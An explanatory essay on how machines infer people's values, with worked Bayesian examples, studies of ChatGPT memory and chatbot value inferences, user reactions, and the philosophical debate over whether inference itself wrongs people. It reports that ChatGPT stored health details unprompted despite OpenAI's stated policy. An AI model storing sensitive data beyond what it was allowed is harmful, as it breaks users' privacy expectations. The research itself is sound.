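# People who do not want their values inferred

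## How machines infer what people value

Value learning means building machines that estimate what people value from evidence such as what they write, buy or linger over, and that act on the estimate. Social networks, advertisers and chatbot makers all practise some version of it, partly because hardly anyone could write down everything they care about. Some people object to this, and a few object to the estimating itself, even if the estimate is correct, nobody else sees it and it is used only to help them.

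Tanya O'Carroll, a Londoner who works on technology policy and human rights, found out in 2017 that she was pregnant. Within weeks, by her account in the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*, her Facebook advertisements had turned to babies and motherhood. She had not yet told people in her private life, "and yet Facebook had already determined that I was pregnant". She sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2022, and Meta eventually agreed to stop using her personal data to target advertising at her. The advertisements are only indirect evidence of what Facebook had worked out. But she found it unnerving that Facebook had guessed correctly before she had chosen to tell anyone, and it isn't obvious that a settlement about advertising answers that complaint.

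### Values, preferences and conclusions

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining values as "trans-situational goals" that guide a person's life and vary in importance to that person. It distinguishes values from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true, and from preferences, which concern what a person selects over something else. A shopper who picks lentils over beef shows a preference. The shopper may believe that cattle farming is cruel, or merely that lentils are cheap. Care for animals would be a value, and if the shopper holds it, it should also affect the choice of shoes and shampoo. Values are worth estimating because they apply across situations, so one good estimate helps predict choices in shops the person has never entered. That may also be why someone would mind the estimate more than a record of one purchase.

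The other distinction is between an observation, which is a fact the person stated or a recorded act, and an inference, which is a conclusion that goes beyond both. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. Her request is an observation. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with her manager or what is wrong with her health, but the language model behind the chatbot can plausibly infer all three because it has general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their bosses. In a fuller version of the example, the user mentions that her fever is back and that she can still send a client handoff that night. The researchers' software infers from this, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to keep the work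 going while ill. That is close to a claim about what she values that she never made herself.

Marketing tends to blur the line between remembering and inferring. David Gaertner's essay on chatbot memory, *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026), quotes the head of Microsoft AI promising that the company's assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". An assistant can store what someone said, but it has to infer who they are from that unless they have spelled it out, so "remembers" is misleading.

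### From a choice to an estimate

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives numerical rewards and learns which behaviour earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Eating lentils, for example, fits a concern for animals, a tight budget and a weak stomach equally well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes how several early methods used a rule of thumb to choose one of the functions that fit, while Ramachandran and Amir (2007) took a Bayesian approach, which assigns a probability to each candidate and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in.

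A food shop's software might divide shoppers into only two types, those who care about animal welfare and those who don't. Before a new shopper buys anything, the software assigns a probability of 0.2 that they care. This probability is the prior, and it might come from a survey or from other customers' records.

The software also needs a model of how each sort of shopper would choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule. Written for a single choice, the probability that a person with value *v* picks option *a* is

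$$P(a \mid v) = \frac{\exp(U_v(a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(U_v(a')/\lambda)}$$

where $U_v(a)$ is how good the option is by the lights of someone with that value, the sum runs over everything on offer, and $\lambda$ sets how erratic the person is. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) spells out the extremes: as $\lambda$ approaches zero the person always takes the best option, and as it grows without limit the person picks at random. In between, better options are likelier without being certain. Say there are two dishes, lentils and beef, and that shoppers who care about animals pick the lentils with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.3. In terms of the formula, lentils beat beef by about $1.39\lambda$ for shoppers who care and lose to it by about $0.85\lambda$ for the rest.

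The shopper picks lentils. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted that choice:

$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{lentils}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.16}{0.40} = 0.40$$

One dinner has doubled the estimate, from 0.2 to 0.40. If the shopper picks lentils again, 0.40 becomes the new prior and the same calculation gives 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. If the shopper had picked beef the first time, the estimate would have dropped from 0.2 to about 0.07. A choice leaves the estimate unchanged only if both sorts of shopper make it equally often, which is not true of either dish here.

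Even if every number in the model is right, a probability of 0.64 means that 36 in 100 shoppers with this record do not care about animals, and the software cannot tell which ones. The figure may also be too high, because the second step treats the two dinners as separate pieces of evidence. If the shopper had bought a large bag of lentils on special offer, the second dinner would add very little to the first. *Showing versus Doing* multiplies the probabilities of successive actions in the same way, assuming that a person's way of choosing stays fixed and depends only on the current situation.

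Another assumption is that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this a big limitation because people are often still learning. For a few weeks, someone who has just given up meat and cannot yet cook without it will look like someone who doesn't much care about avoiding it. The paper models a learner who starts badly and improves. It proves that some algorithms can recover the learner's preferences in some settings, and that no algorithm can guarantee this in others.

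### What the estimates are for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine that uses an estimate like this to help the person it describes. They proposed what is now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a prior over it and learns more by watching what the human does. The robot shares the human's reward instead of copying the human's reward function, because a robot that copied it from someone who gets coffee every morning would end up pursuing coffee for itself.

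In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each to the human, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The human goes first and can make two items, after which the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A human acting alone would make two paperclips. If the robot assumes the human chose this way, and starts out treating all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it raises its average estimate to 0.75 and makes 90 more paperclips, for a total reward of about 47.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human therefore does better by acting against a real preference so that the robot estimates it more accurately.

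This is attractive if one wants to be understood, and it shows how little room the model leaves for anyone who doesn't. The reward in the 2016 formulation depends on states of the world, actions and $\theta$. The contents of the robot's estimate do not enter into it, so a human who minds being estimated has nowhere to register the fact. Nor could one easily take the estimate out, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint behaviour needs nothing from the past except the current state of the world and the robot's probabilities for $\theta$. (Some researchers do without it: *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has the machine maximise empowerment, a measure of how much a person's present actions influence what happens later.)

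Current work uses the same basic method. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helping to build a shape out of blocks revises its probabilities over possible target shapes after every human move. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply this method to chatbots in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Nobody can list every intention a user might have, so a language model proposes a handful in plain words and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then compares the expected benefit of asking a question, minus the bother to the user, with that of acting at once. It estimates the user's intention for the current task, which is narrower than a value. Asking a question does not replace this estimation, because the assistant uses the answer to update its probabilities.

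Recommender systems mostly predict what people will do rather than infer what they value. Instagram's feed is a clear case of profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes models that predict how likely a user is to comment on a post, visit its author's profile or scroll past. Their inputs include the time the user has spent on an author over the past 84 days and how often the user watched videos with the sound on in the past week. The predicted actions presumably reflect the user's values to some extent. Ranking systems can also use values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders posts by Schwartz's values and mentions learning a user's priorities from past behaviour as one option. In its experiments, participants instead reported their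 priorities, through a questionnaire in one study and a slider for each value in the other.

Language models can write down their estimates of what a person values as sentences. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions being vegetarian, and ChatGPT should take that into account in later chats. Since 2025, ChatGPT has also organised memories from a user's chat history in the background, without the user having to ask it to remember any particular item. OpenAI calls this process "dreaming". In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users and found that 96% had appeared without an explicit request. They detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding. About half the entries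 (52%) held psychological information, such as a fear of failure over major career decisions.

Dash and colleagues also judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. This is reassuring about accuracy, but an entry such as "Has a fear of failure" can be well supported by a conversation and still be an interpretation. The entry gives no probability, whereas the shop's software kept its figure of 0.64, which showed a 0.36 chance that its inference was wrong.

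Models can also estimate values in the full sense. Yun and colleagues had a language model fill in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire on behalf of people who had chatted casually with a bot for about a month. The model's answers agreed moderately with the people's own.

### What people object to

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what software had inferred from their chat histories. Most reactions were mild, but the complaints were about quite different things.

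| Target | A participant's complaint | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the inference | Accepts a conclusion about her planning habits as accurate, but asks "Why it would want to know that" | Not drawing the conclusion |
| Storing it | Would allow it in one chat, "and then it would be forgotten" | Deletion |
| Using it | Fears that advertisers who know a weakness will build "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people | A bar on that use |
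| Passing it on | "always ask me about sharing with third party" | Permission each time |
| Getting it wrong | "chat, you're wrong" | Correction |

The right-hand column tests whether a person is a refuser, meaning someone who objects to an inference being made at all, whatever its accuracy or later use. Deletion, a bar on use, a request for permission and a correction all come after someone or something has drawn the conclusion, so a person who would be satisfied by one of them has a different complaint.

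The programmer Simon Willison objects to how ChatGPT uses its profile of him, although he at first sounds like a refuser. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives, which he had mentioned in earlier chats. He then got ChatGPT to print its summary of him, which he found startlingly detailed and, on the whole, sensibly edited. He objected that the summary fed into every new chat without his permission or control, and he asked for memory confined to a single project. OpenAI released that feature three months later. A switch that limits where the profile goes can therefore meet his complaint.

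O'Carroll's objection is harder to classify. Her lawsuit concerned how Meta used her data, and under the agreement as the BBC reports it, Meta could still infer her interests for purposes other than direct marketing. But her remark about what Facebook had "already determined" concerns the inference itself, so she may well have objected to both and sued over the one the law let her challenge. The participant who asked why the system would want to know about her planning comes closest to refusing inference outright, but even she might have accepted it if given a good reason. Few people state an unconditional refusal of inference, so refusers should be counted with care. The position is still coherent, since a person can say "yes, that's true of me, and I would rather you had not worked it out".

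Refusing inference is different from withholding data, which is what someone does by paying cash so that the shop has no record. A refuser may willingly hand over the record, because the shop needs it to deliver the lentils, and object only to the shop using the lentils to infer a concern for animal welfare. Alice, likewise, has to mention sick leave to get her email written. Withholding also protects people less well than a refusal that others respect. Monteiro and colleagues point out that people struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from a text, and that reducing the input cannot fully determine what the model will infer from the rest. Even a blank record can be informative. If shoppers who care about animals hide their purchases more often than others do, the same arithmetic as before gives a higher estimate that a shopper with no record cares about animals.

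Disputing a result is even further from refusing to have one's values inferred. The participant who wanted to answer "chat, you're wrong" was complaining that a single request had been treated as a lasting trait, and a better inference would have satisfied her. Products increasingly let users make such corrections. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a list of the topics behind a user's recommendations, which the user can add to or remove from. This helps people who find a wrong topic on their list, but it is nearly useless to those who don't want their values inferred, because removing a topic also expresses a preference, which the system uses to adjust what it recommends next.

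## What chatbots infer about their users, and how users react

To count refusers, researchers would have to show people accurate conclusions about themselves and find out who objects to anyone having drawn them. Yun and colleagues and Monteiro and colleagues both let people read what a language model had concluded from their own chats, and recorded their reactions. Dash and colleagues did not ask for reactions, but the memory entries they analysed come from ChatGPT itself rather than from software built for a study. None of these researchers set out to count refusers, so any count has to rely on numbers they collected for other reasons.

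### Guessing values from a month of chat

Yun and colleagues recruited 20 people in their twenties through their own contacts. Each participant chatted at least a few times a month with Day, a bot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and they sent it an average of 159 messages over 24 days. The researchers instructed Day to act like a good friend and bring up new topics, but the instructions did not mention values. The participants also answered Schwartz's questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much they resemble that person from 1 to 6. A language model also filled in the questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using only the chats.

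The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would match only one answer in six and come within one point between a third and a half of the time, depending on what the answers were. Across the 19 values, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the participants' own was about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

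Some of that correlation probably doesn't come from the chats. Most people rate caring for their friends above having power over others, so a model that gave everyone the same typical profile would still match their answers to some extent. For example, the model came within one point on 74.6% of answers about the freedom to develop one's own ideas, but its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, was only 0.01. Presumably nearly all of these young people rated that freedom highly, so a high guess was safe but didn't distinguish between them. The model was better at telling people apart on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

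Each participant also compared the two profiles as charts, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the one from their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's. Some of the five blamed their own questionnaire answers. One had misread a few items, and a Korean participant thought she had kept too close to the middle of the scale. Some of the errors attributed to the model here may therefore come from mistakes in the questionnaire answers.

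At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them. Some of the 13 may already have thought so before the study. They had also just read the model's explanations of its answers during the interview, and those explanations could be persuasive even when the answers were doubtful.

### When silence counts as an answer

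One participant, a doctoral student in educational technology, gave 5 out of 6 to an item about wanting his country to be secure and stable, and the model gave it 2. He had never discussed the subject with Day. Writing in his voice, the model explained that it was "not really something I think about". When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, meaning deference to a machine's output. More charitably, the student, who himself said that people answer questionnaires in ways that make them feel better, may have caught himself doing it. But the model's only reason for the low score was that the topic had not come up, so if it corrected him, it did so largely by luck. People can also think something is important without thinking about it often. Someone in a stable country may go years without thinking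 about its stability and would still be appalled to lose it.

Other participants reacted differently to the same kind of error. A café worker rated caring for nature 6, the highest score, but the model gave him a 2. He was surprised, because he had talked to Day about meditation and thought the connection to nature was obvious. A historian rated herself 5 on the same item and also got a 2, but she decided the lower score was fair because she did little for nature despite caring about it.

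The calculation for the food shop can show when silence is evidence. Silence lowers the estimate only to the extent that people who hold the value would have been likelier to mention it. Suppose that 60% of people care about their country's stability, that 10% of those who care would bring it up in a month of chatting, and that 5% of the rest would too, perhaps to complain about politicians who go on about it. After a month of silence,

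$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.90}{0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.54}{0.92} \approx 0.59$$

which is almost where the estimate started. If 90% of those who care would have brought it up, the same silence would cut the estimate to about 0.14. The model scored the student as though national stability were something people always mention to their friends if they care about it. The questionnaire format encourages this, because it requires a number for every item and "no evidence" is not among the answers.

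The software attached a confidence figure to each answer, but the figure did not always fall when the evidence was thin or ambiguous. For example, a business analyst had written to Day, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist". The model gave her a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, with 95% confidence. She had given herself a 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

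The model can still be right about a subject the user has never discussed. A history graduate had never discussed national security either, yet he and the model both rated the item 5. The model had inferred its answer from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and he was impressed by how precise it was. Someone who keeps quiet about a value therefore risks the model inferring it from something else or, if it can't, recording the opposite.

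### What ChatGPT had stored

Day existed only for research, whereas the memories that Dash and colleagues examined came from ordinary use of ChatGPT. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT records between July 2025 and January 2026 from 300 users, whom they paid to request the records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donate them. Dash and colleagues searched the records of 80 of these users for traces of the tool that ChatGPT used to save memories. They found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 people. A search for trigger words detected only 25 of these people asking ChatGPT to remember or forget something.

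About 52% of the entries ChatGPT stored contain psychological content. Of these psychological entries, 73% include wishes, preferences or goals. The category that covers values, self-image and beliefs about the world appears in 11% of them, or about 6% of all entries. However, one could estimate people's values from what they want.

The 84% figure for entries grounded in the user's words measures overlap in wording. Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each entry followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% of entries as stating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported, though it is probably true. Some of the apparently unsupported entries came from uploaded files that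 GPT-4o could not see. Most entries were therefore closer to observations than to inferences, and somewhere between a seventh and a quarter went beyond what the user had said.

OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details on its own initiative, but 35% of the participants with saved memories had health information among them. The exact percentage is uncertain because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and its labels for personal data matched the researchers' only 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100 entries.

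ChatGPT's memory has changed considerably since then. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the old saved memories as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. That is hard to reconcile with logs in which 96% of entries had no detectable request. The search for saved memories probably also missed what ChatGPT was already compiling in the background, which OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* calls "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats".

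In June 2026 OpenAI began moving users to a system that relies mainly on this background process, which revises what ChatGPT has stored as new chats come in. Thurrott quotes the company's explanation that the old entries became outdated and could contradict one another, as when one said a user was training for a marathon and another said the user had sprained an ankle. Users can now read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the summary may leave out things ChatGPT uses.

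The 96% figure is therefore out of date, but that would not reassure people who do not want their values inferred. The new system combines many conversations, which probably raises the share of inference, though the older entries cannot show by how much. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore and steers the user away from crowded food halls because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". The answer does not show whether the user said so or ChatGPT inferred it.

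### The inferences people minded

Monteiro and colleagues had their 18 participants upload their chat histories to a website. The software read at most four messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations. It made an average of 411 inferences per person from 208 messages, or about two per message. That was too many to rate, so each participant was asked to rate 12. They chose six that stood out to them, one from each of six categories such as goals and relationships. The software added the six it had scored as most sensitive, using questions based on contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. One participant was one inference short, so there were 215 ratings in total.

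Participants' average response to the statement "I am comfortable with the system having made this inference about me" was 3.97 out of 5. The statement is about making the inference, not storing or using it, so it comes closer to measuring refusal than anything else in these studies. The software had picked half of the inferences for their sensitivity, so people would probably be even more comfortable with a random selection. Afterwards, participants scored high on "interested" (4.33) and low on "upset" (1.67), and one compared the experience to reading a journal.

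Even so, 14 of the 18 participants rated their comfort with at least one inference at 1 or 2. Inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising had the lowest average rating, 1.74. Intrusive inferences that people had expected averaged 3.17, although there were only 12 of these, and those that were neither intrusive nor surprising averaged 4.82. Fifteen participants wondered how the system could have known. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected anyone to draw it from what she had typed.

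O'Carroll's reaction to the baby advertisements was much the same. If surprise accounts for a large part of the discomfort, some of it may fade as people learn what language models can do, and an objection that fades in this way is not quite a refusal of inference. (People do also get used to things they had good reason to object to.)

Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of these (14%) were not worth the system knowing. Fifteen accurate inferences made participants uncomfortable, as did 22 wrong ones. Only the discomfort with the 15 accurate ones, which are 7% of all the inferences, could be an objection to inference itself rather than to errors, and some of it looks like worry about exposure. One participant disliked an inference about legal records and gender identity "especially in the current political climate". Another did not want anyone to learn what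 was new in some unpublished research.

A more limited kind of refusal was common, however. Seventeen of the 18 participants pointed to at least one accurate inference that they thought went too far. The most common reason, given by 12 of them, was that the inference concerned a part of life they didn't associate with ChatGPT. One participant used it mainly for work and saw no need for it to "remember stuff about family". Such people accept inference in general but want certain subjects left out. Counting only people who refuse all inference would miss nearly everyone in the study who objected in this way.

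Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what purpose. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company using it to improve future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 for other companies' tools using it to act on the user's behalf. The nine participants most concerned about privacy in general still averaged 3.56 for the AI company. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't separate discomfort with the recipient from discomfort with the purpose. The answers about outside tools are weaker evidence because about half the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

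Most of the participants who chatted with Day made a similar distinction. Yun and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 had not felt uneasy about an AI analysing their conversations, but 17 were concerned about companies using the technique to build profiles of people's values.

According to Yildirim, OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026 and can use past conversations and memories to choose advertisements for people who have personalised advertising switched on. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see the conversations or the memories. This arrangement falls between two of the questions that Monteiro and colleagues asked, because the AI company uses the inference and the advertiser benefits from it. Their participants might have been more comfortable with this than with advertisers using the inference themselves, but they were not asked about it.

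Comfort ratings can also hide an objection. One participant explained being comfortable by saying that help with emails outweighed the intrusion on personal boundaries, and spoke of having "consented and signed away that violation". On a five-point scale, this person looks much like someone with no objection, but someone who accepts such a trade may still wish it were less intrusive.

### Why these studies cannot count refusers

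It is not known how many of these participants were refusers, because nobody asked them whether they would object to an inference that was accurate, stayed private and served only to help them. There were probably very few, and there may have been none. Of the 20 people who chatted with Day, 14 said they were not uneasy about the analysis. The other six may have been uneasy or undecided, but neither amounts to refusing. Monteiro and colleagues describe people who wanted particular inferences removed, but nobody who rejected inference altogether. Fifteen of the 80 people in the ChatGPT memory study had no stored memories. Some of them may have switched memory off on principle, while others may never have typed anything that ChatGPT saved.

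The clearest rejection comes from an earlier set of interviews with 18 Chinese users, mostly students. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) quote a software engineering student who said of ChatGPT's memory, "I don't want this kind of memory", and who wanted each use of the model to be independent of the others. The student flatly refused memory, but a chatbot could meet that demand and still infer anything during a conversation, as long as it forgot it afterwards. Another participant thought memories should be "user-edited, no need for the LLM to refine". That is closer to refusing inference, because ChatGPT could keep what the person wrote but not add an interpretation.

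Even if none of the participants in these studies had refused, that would be weak evidence that few people would, because of how the participants were recruited. Monteiro and colleagues offered $20 to people who would upload their chat histories and let OpenAI's systems process excerpts from them. Fifteen of their 18 participants used language models every day. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people who had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and were willing to hand them over. Yun and colleagues needed people who would chat with a bot for weeks and then be interviewed about what it had gathered. People who object to being modelled have a reason to decline each of these invitations, and many would not have had enough chat history to qualify.

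A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of ChatGPT users are refusers and that they are a fifth as likely as other users to volunteer. Refusers would then make up about 2% of the volunteers:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.022$$

A study of 18 volunteers would have about a two in three chance of including no refusers. Even if the researchers could draw 18 users at random and make all of them take part, they would still have no refusers in the sample about 15% of the time.

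A large survey could do better, because it would not need anyone's chats. But it would have to ask about an inference that is accurate, is not shared with anyone else and is meant to help. Otherwise people might say no only because they fear mistakes or advertisers. Surveys that ask patients whether a computer should predict their treatment wishes come closer to this design, although illness is an unusual setting.

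People's answers to abstract questions may also change once they see a real inference. Monteiro and colleagues mention earlier research in which people grew less concerned after looking at a dashboard of their own data, and most participants in their own study were more curious than upset. But one woman became more concerned when the software used her chats about caring for a relative and keeping up with her courses to infer something about how she persevered under strain. "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI", she said. She used ChatGPT regularly, and might well have said in a survey the day before that she didn't mind such inferences.

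## Whether inferring someone's values wrongs them

Most of the people in these studies who disliked an inference also had other reasons to worry, such as advertisers, leaks or mistakes. To set those worries aside, suppose that someone correctly infers a person's values from lawfully held information, and that nobody ever shares the inference or acts on it. Any complaint that remains is about the inference itself.

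Friends infer each other's values as readily as companies infer their customers'. Ruth never talks about politics, even with Dan, her friend of twenty years. But Dan has seen which newspaper she reads and which jokes she doesn't laugh at, and he realizes how she must vote. He is right, tells nobody, and treats her just as he did before. (A vote is not itself a value, but Dan inferred hers from what he thinks Ruth cares about.) Few people would say Dan did anything wrong. Anyone who objects to a company inferring Ruth's politics from her shopping therefore has to explain either how Dan's case differs or why he did wrong too.

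To wrong Ruth is to give her in particular grounds for complaint. Violating one of her rights would be the clearest way to do this, and most of the dispute has been about rights.

### Waiving a fact and what it shows

The case that inferring someone's values does not wrong them begins with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's "The Right to Privacy" (1975). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson argued that other rights, notably those to property and bodily security, could explain everything that people protect as private. For example, someone who owns a picture has a right that others not look at it. On Thomson's view, the owner waives that right by inviting people to look, or even by absent-mindedly leaving the picture where visitors would have trouble not seeing it.

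Thomson did not discuss what visitors may conclude from the picture. Two of her critics, Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that her reasoning seems to cover this as well. If it is a school photograph, visitors may work out which school it was and how happy the owner was there. Applied to Ruth, the argument has three steps:

1. Ruth let Dan see what she reads and what she laughs at, so she has waived any right that he not know these things.
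2. Whoever waives a right over a fact also waives it over whatever the fact shows.
3. Dan therefore violates no right of Ruth's by concluding how she votes.

Thomson would have allowed Dan to do much more. Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* quotes her view that acquaintances who gossip about someone don't violate any of that person's rights if they got the information innocently.

Mainz (2022) defends the second step in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. Mainz's Inference Principle states that if people have come by information legitimately, nothing they infer from it breaches anyone's privacy rights. The principle covers companies as well as individuals. It does not apply to inferences from stolen data, and it leaves open whether someone might do wrong in another way, such as by using the result to manipulate voters.

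Mainz gives two main examples. In the first, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis in his living room, and sends pictures. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, so he infers that Smith does. Smith did not know that dialysis implies this, and would rather Tom didn't know it. In the second, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, technical details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, discovers that owners of that type of truck very probably vote Republican, and has his computer calculate the probability that Jones does. Jones does always vote Republican and doesn't want Tim to know. Mainz finds it intuitive that neither Tom nor Tim violates anyone's right to privacy.

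Both examples rely on an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of property, that whatever arises from an unobjectionable situation by unobjectionable steps is itself unobjectionable. Mainz adds Thomson's claim that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". If so, any violation must lie in how someone came to know, and Tom and Tim came to know by legitimate steps.

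A refuser will answer that one of those steps was the inference, which is the step in dispute, and Nozick's idea can't show that it was unobjectionable. The two examples also differ in a way that matters. Mainz says that information is closed under entailment, so that giving up a fact gives up whatever follows from it. That is natural enough for dialysis and kidneys, but owning a truck does not entail voting Republican. Jones supplied only the fact about his truck, and Tim needed a correlation that he found in other people's records. Mainz holds that the kind of inference makes no relevant difference. Still, it is harder to believe that Jones gave away his politics when he talked about his truck, and inferences about values nearly always depend on correlations like this one.

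Mainz makes a concession in a footnote that could matter more than either example. Suppose Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what he could infer from the answer, and also knew that Smith didn't realise this and would have objected. Mainz allows that Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, so the principle would not apply. A company that invites people to chat with a language model, and understands far better than they do what the model can infer, is in a similar position to Tom in this case. Mainz notes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. But people can know this and still not know what a particular message gives away, as the surprise of most of Monteiro and colleagues' participants suggests.

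### What a person did not mean to reveal

Rumbold and Wilson reject the second step. They argue that a person can waive a right only by meaning to. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in the car has not given the car away, and whoever drives off in it is a thief. Likewise, someone can reveal one fact on purpose without meaning to reveal everything others could infer from it, and so keep their right over the rest.

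Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who keeps a rare genetic disorder secret. To support medical research, she posts her DNA online, unaware that specialists can detect the disorder from it. One of them, Brian, detects it and tells the newspapers. Most people would agree that Brian wrongs her, but he published what he found, so the example doesn't isolate the inference. In a version that does, Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces the disorder from the stories she tells. Rumbold and Wilson accept that if Holmes knows she is keeping her condition private, he infringes her right to privacy merely by trying to deduce it.

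Defenders of a duty not to infer private facts about people acknowledge that it sounds strange, and they limit it. Infringing the duty can be justified, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life. The duty covers only what the person making the inference has reason to think someone wanted to keep private. It lapses when people can't help drawing the conclusion. For example, if a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a cordon bleu chef and then serves a bad coq au vin, the guests will know the truth as soon as they taste it.

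Mainz replies that a waiver may not require intention, since on some accounts consent depends on what people communicate rather than what they intend. Mainz also considers a case in which Tim knew about the link between trucks and voting before Jones moved in, and knew that he wouldn't be able to stop himself from inferring how Jones votes if he learned what Jones drives. Tim could still avoid the inference by not finding out, so on Rumbold and Wilson's view he would apparently have to look away when Jones comes home and put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck. Mainz argues that if this duty lapses because it is too demanding, the right behind it can't be as important as Rumbold and Wilson suppose.

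This argument works well against a rule for neighbours, because Tim can't help drawing conclusions. But people choose to build and run a company's voter model, and they could choose not to without having to stop listening to anyone. So the exemption for conclusions that people can't help covers Dan, to whom the thought simply occurred, but not the company. If Dan had spent a month steering dinner conversations towards taxation, he would be closer to Holmes.

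Rumbold and Wilson also exempt judgements of character. They say that whether someone is wise or morally upstanding is not private information, because the moral community decides it. This exemption seems to fit virtues better than values. "Ruth is honest" is a verdict that others can reach about her conduct, while "Ruth thinks honesty matters more than loyalty" reports what she treats as important. People can care a great deal about honesty and still lie, and they can care about it without telling anyone.

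The right that Rumbold and Wilson describe covers only some people who do not want their values inferred, because it protects what a person wanted to keep private. It would not cover a shopper who tells everyone at work that she cares about animals but does not want the food shop to infer this from the lentils she buys.

### A prediction and an X-ray

In *Don't Look* (2021), the philosopher Lauritz Munch compares two ways a snoop could find out what is in someone's private safe. The snoop could X-ray the safe, which almost everyone would see as a violation. Or the snoop could predict the contents from mundane facts about the owner, with about the same reliability. Munch argues that there is no principled reason to treat the two differently. Whatever makes the X-ray wrong, whether the risk that someone will abuse the information or the owner's loss of control over it, can also make the prediction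 wrong.

Munch argues that people can have reason to mind how confident others are about their private affairs, even when that confidence falls short of belief. He is replying to the objection that a prediction yields only a probability. If most people who own a certain truck vote Republican, then Jones, who owns one, probably does too, but many philosophers doubt that such evidence can ever justify outright belief. Munch's reply seems right, because someone who wanted to harass Republicans would not wait for certainty about Jones.

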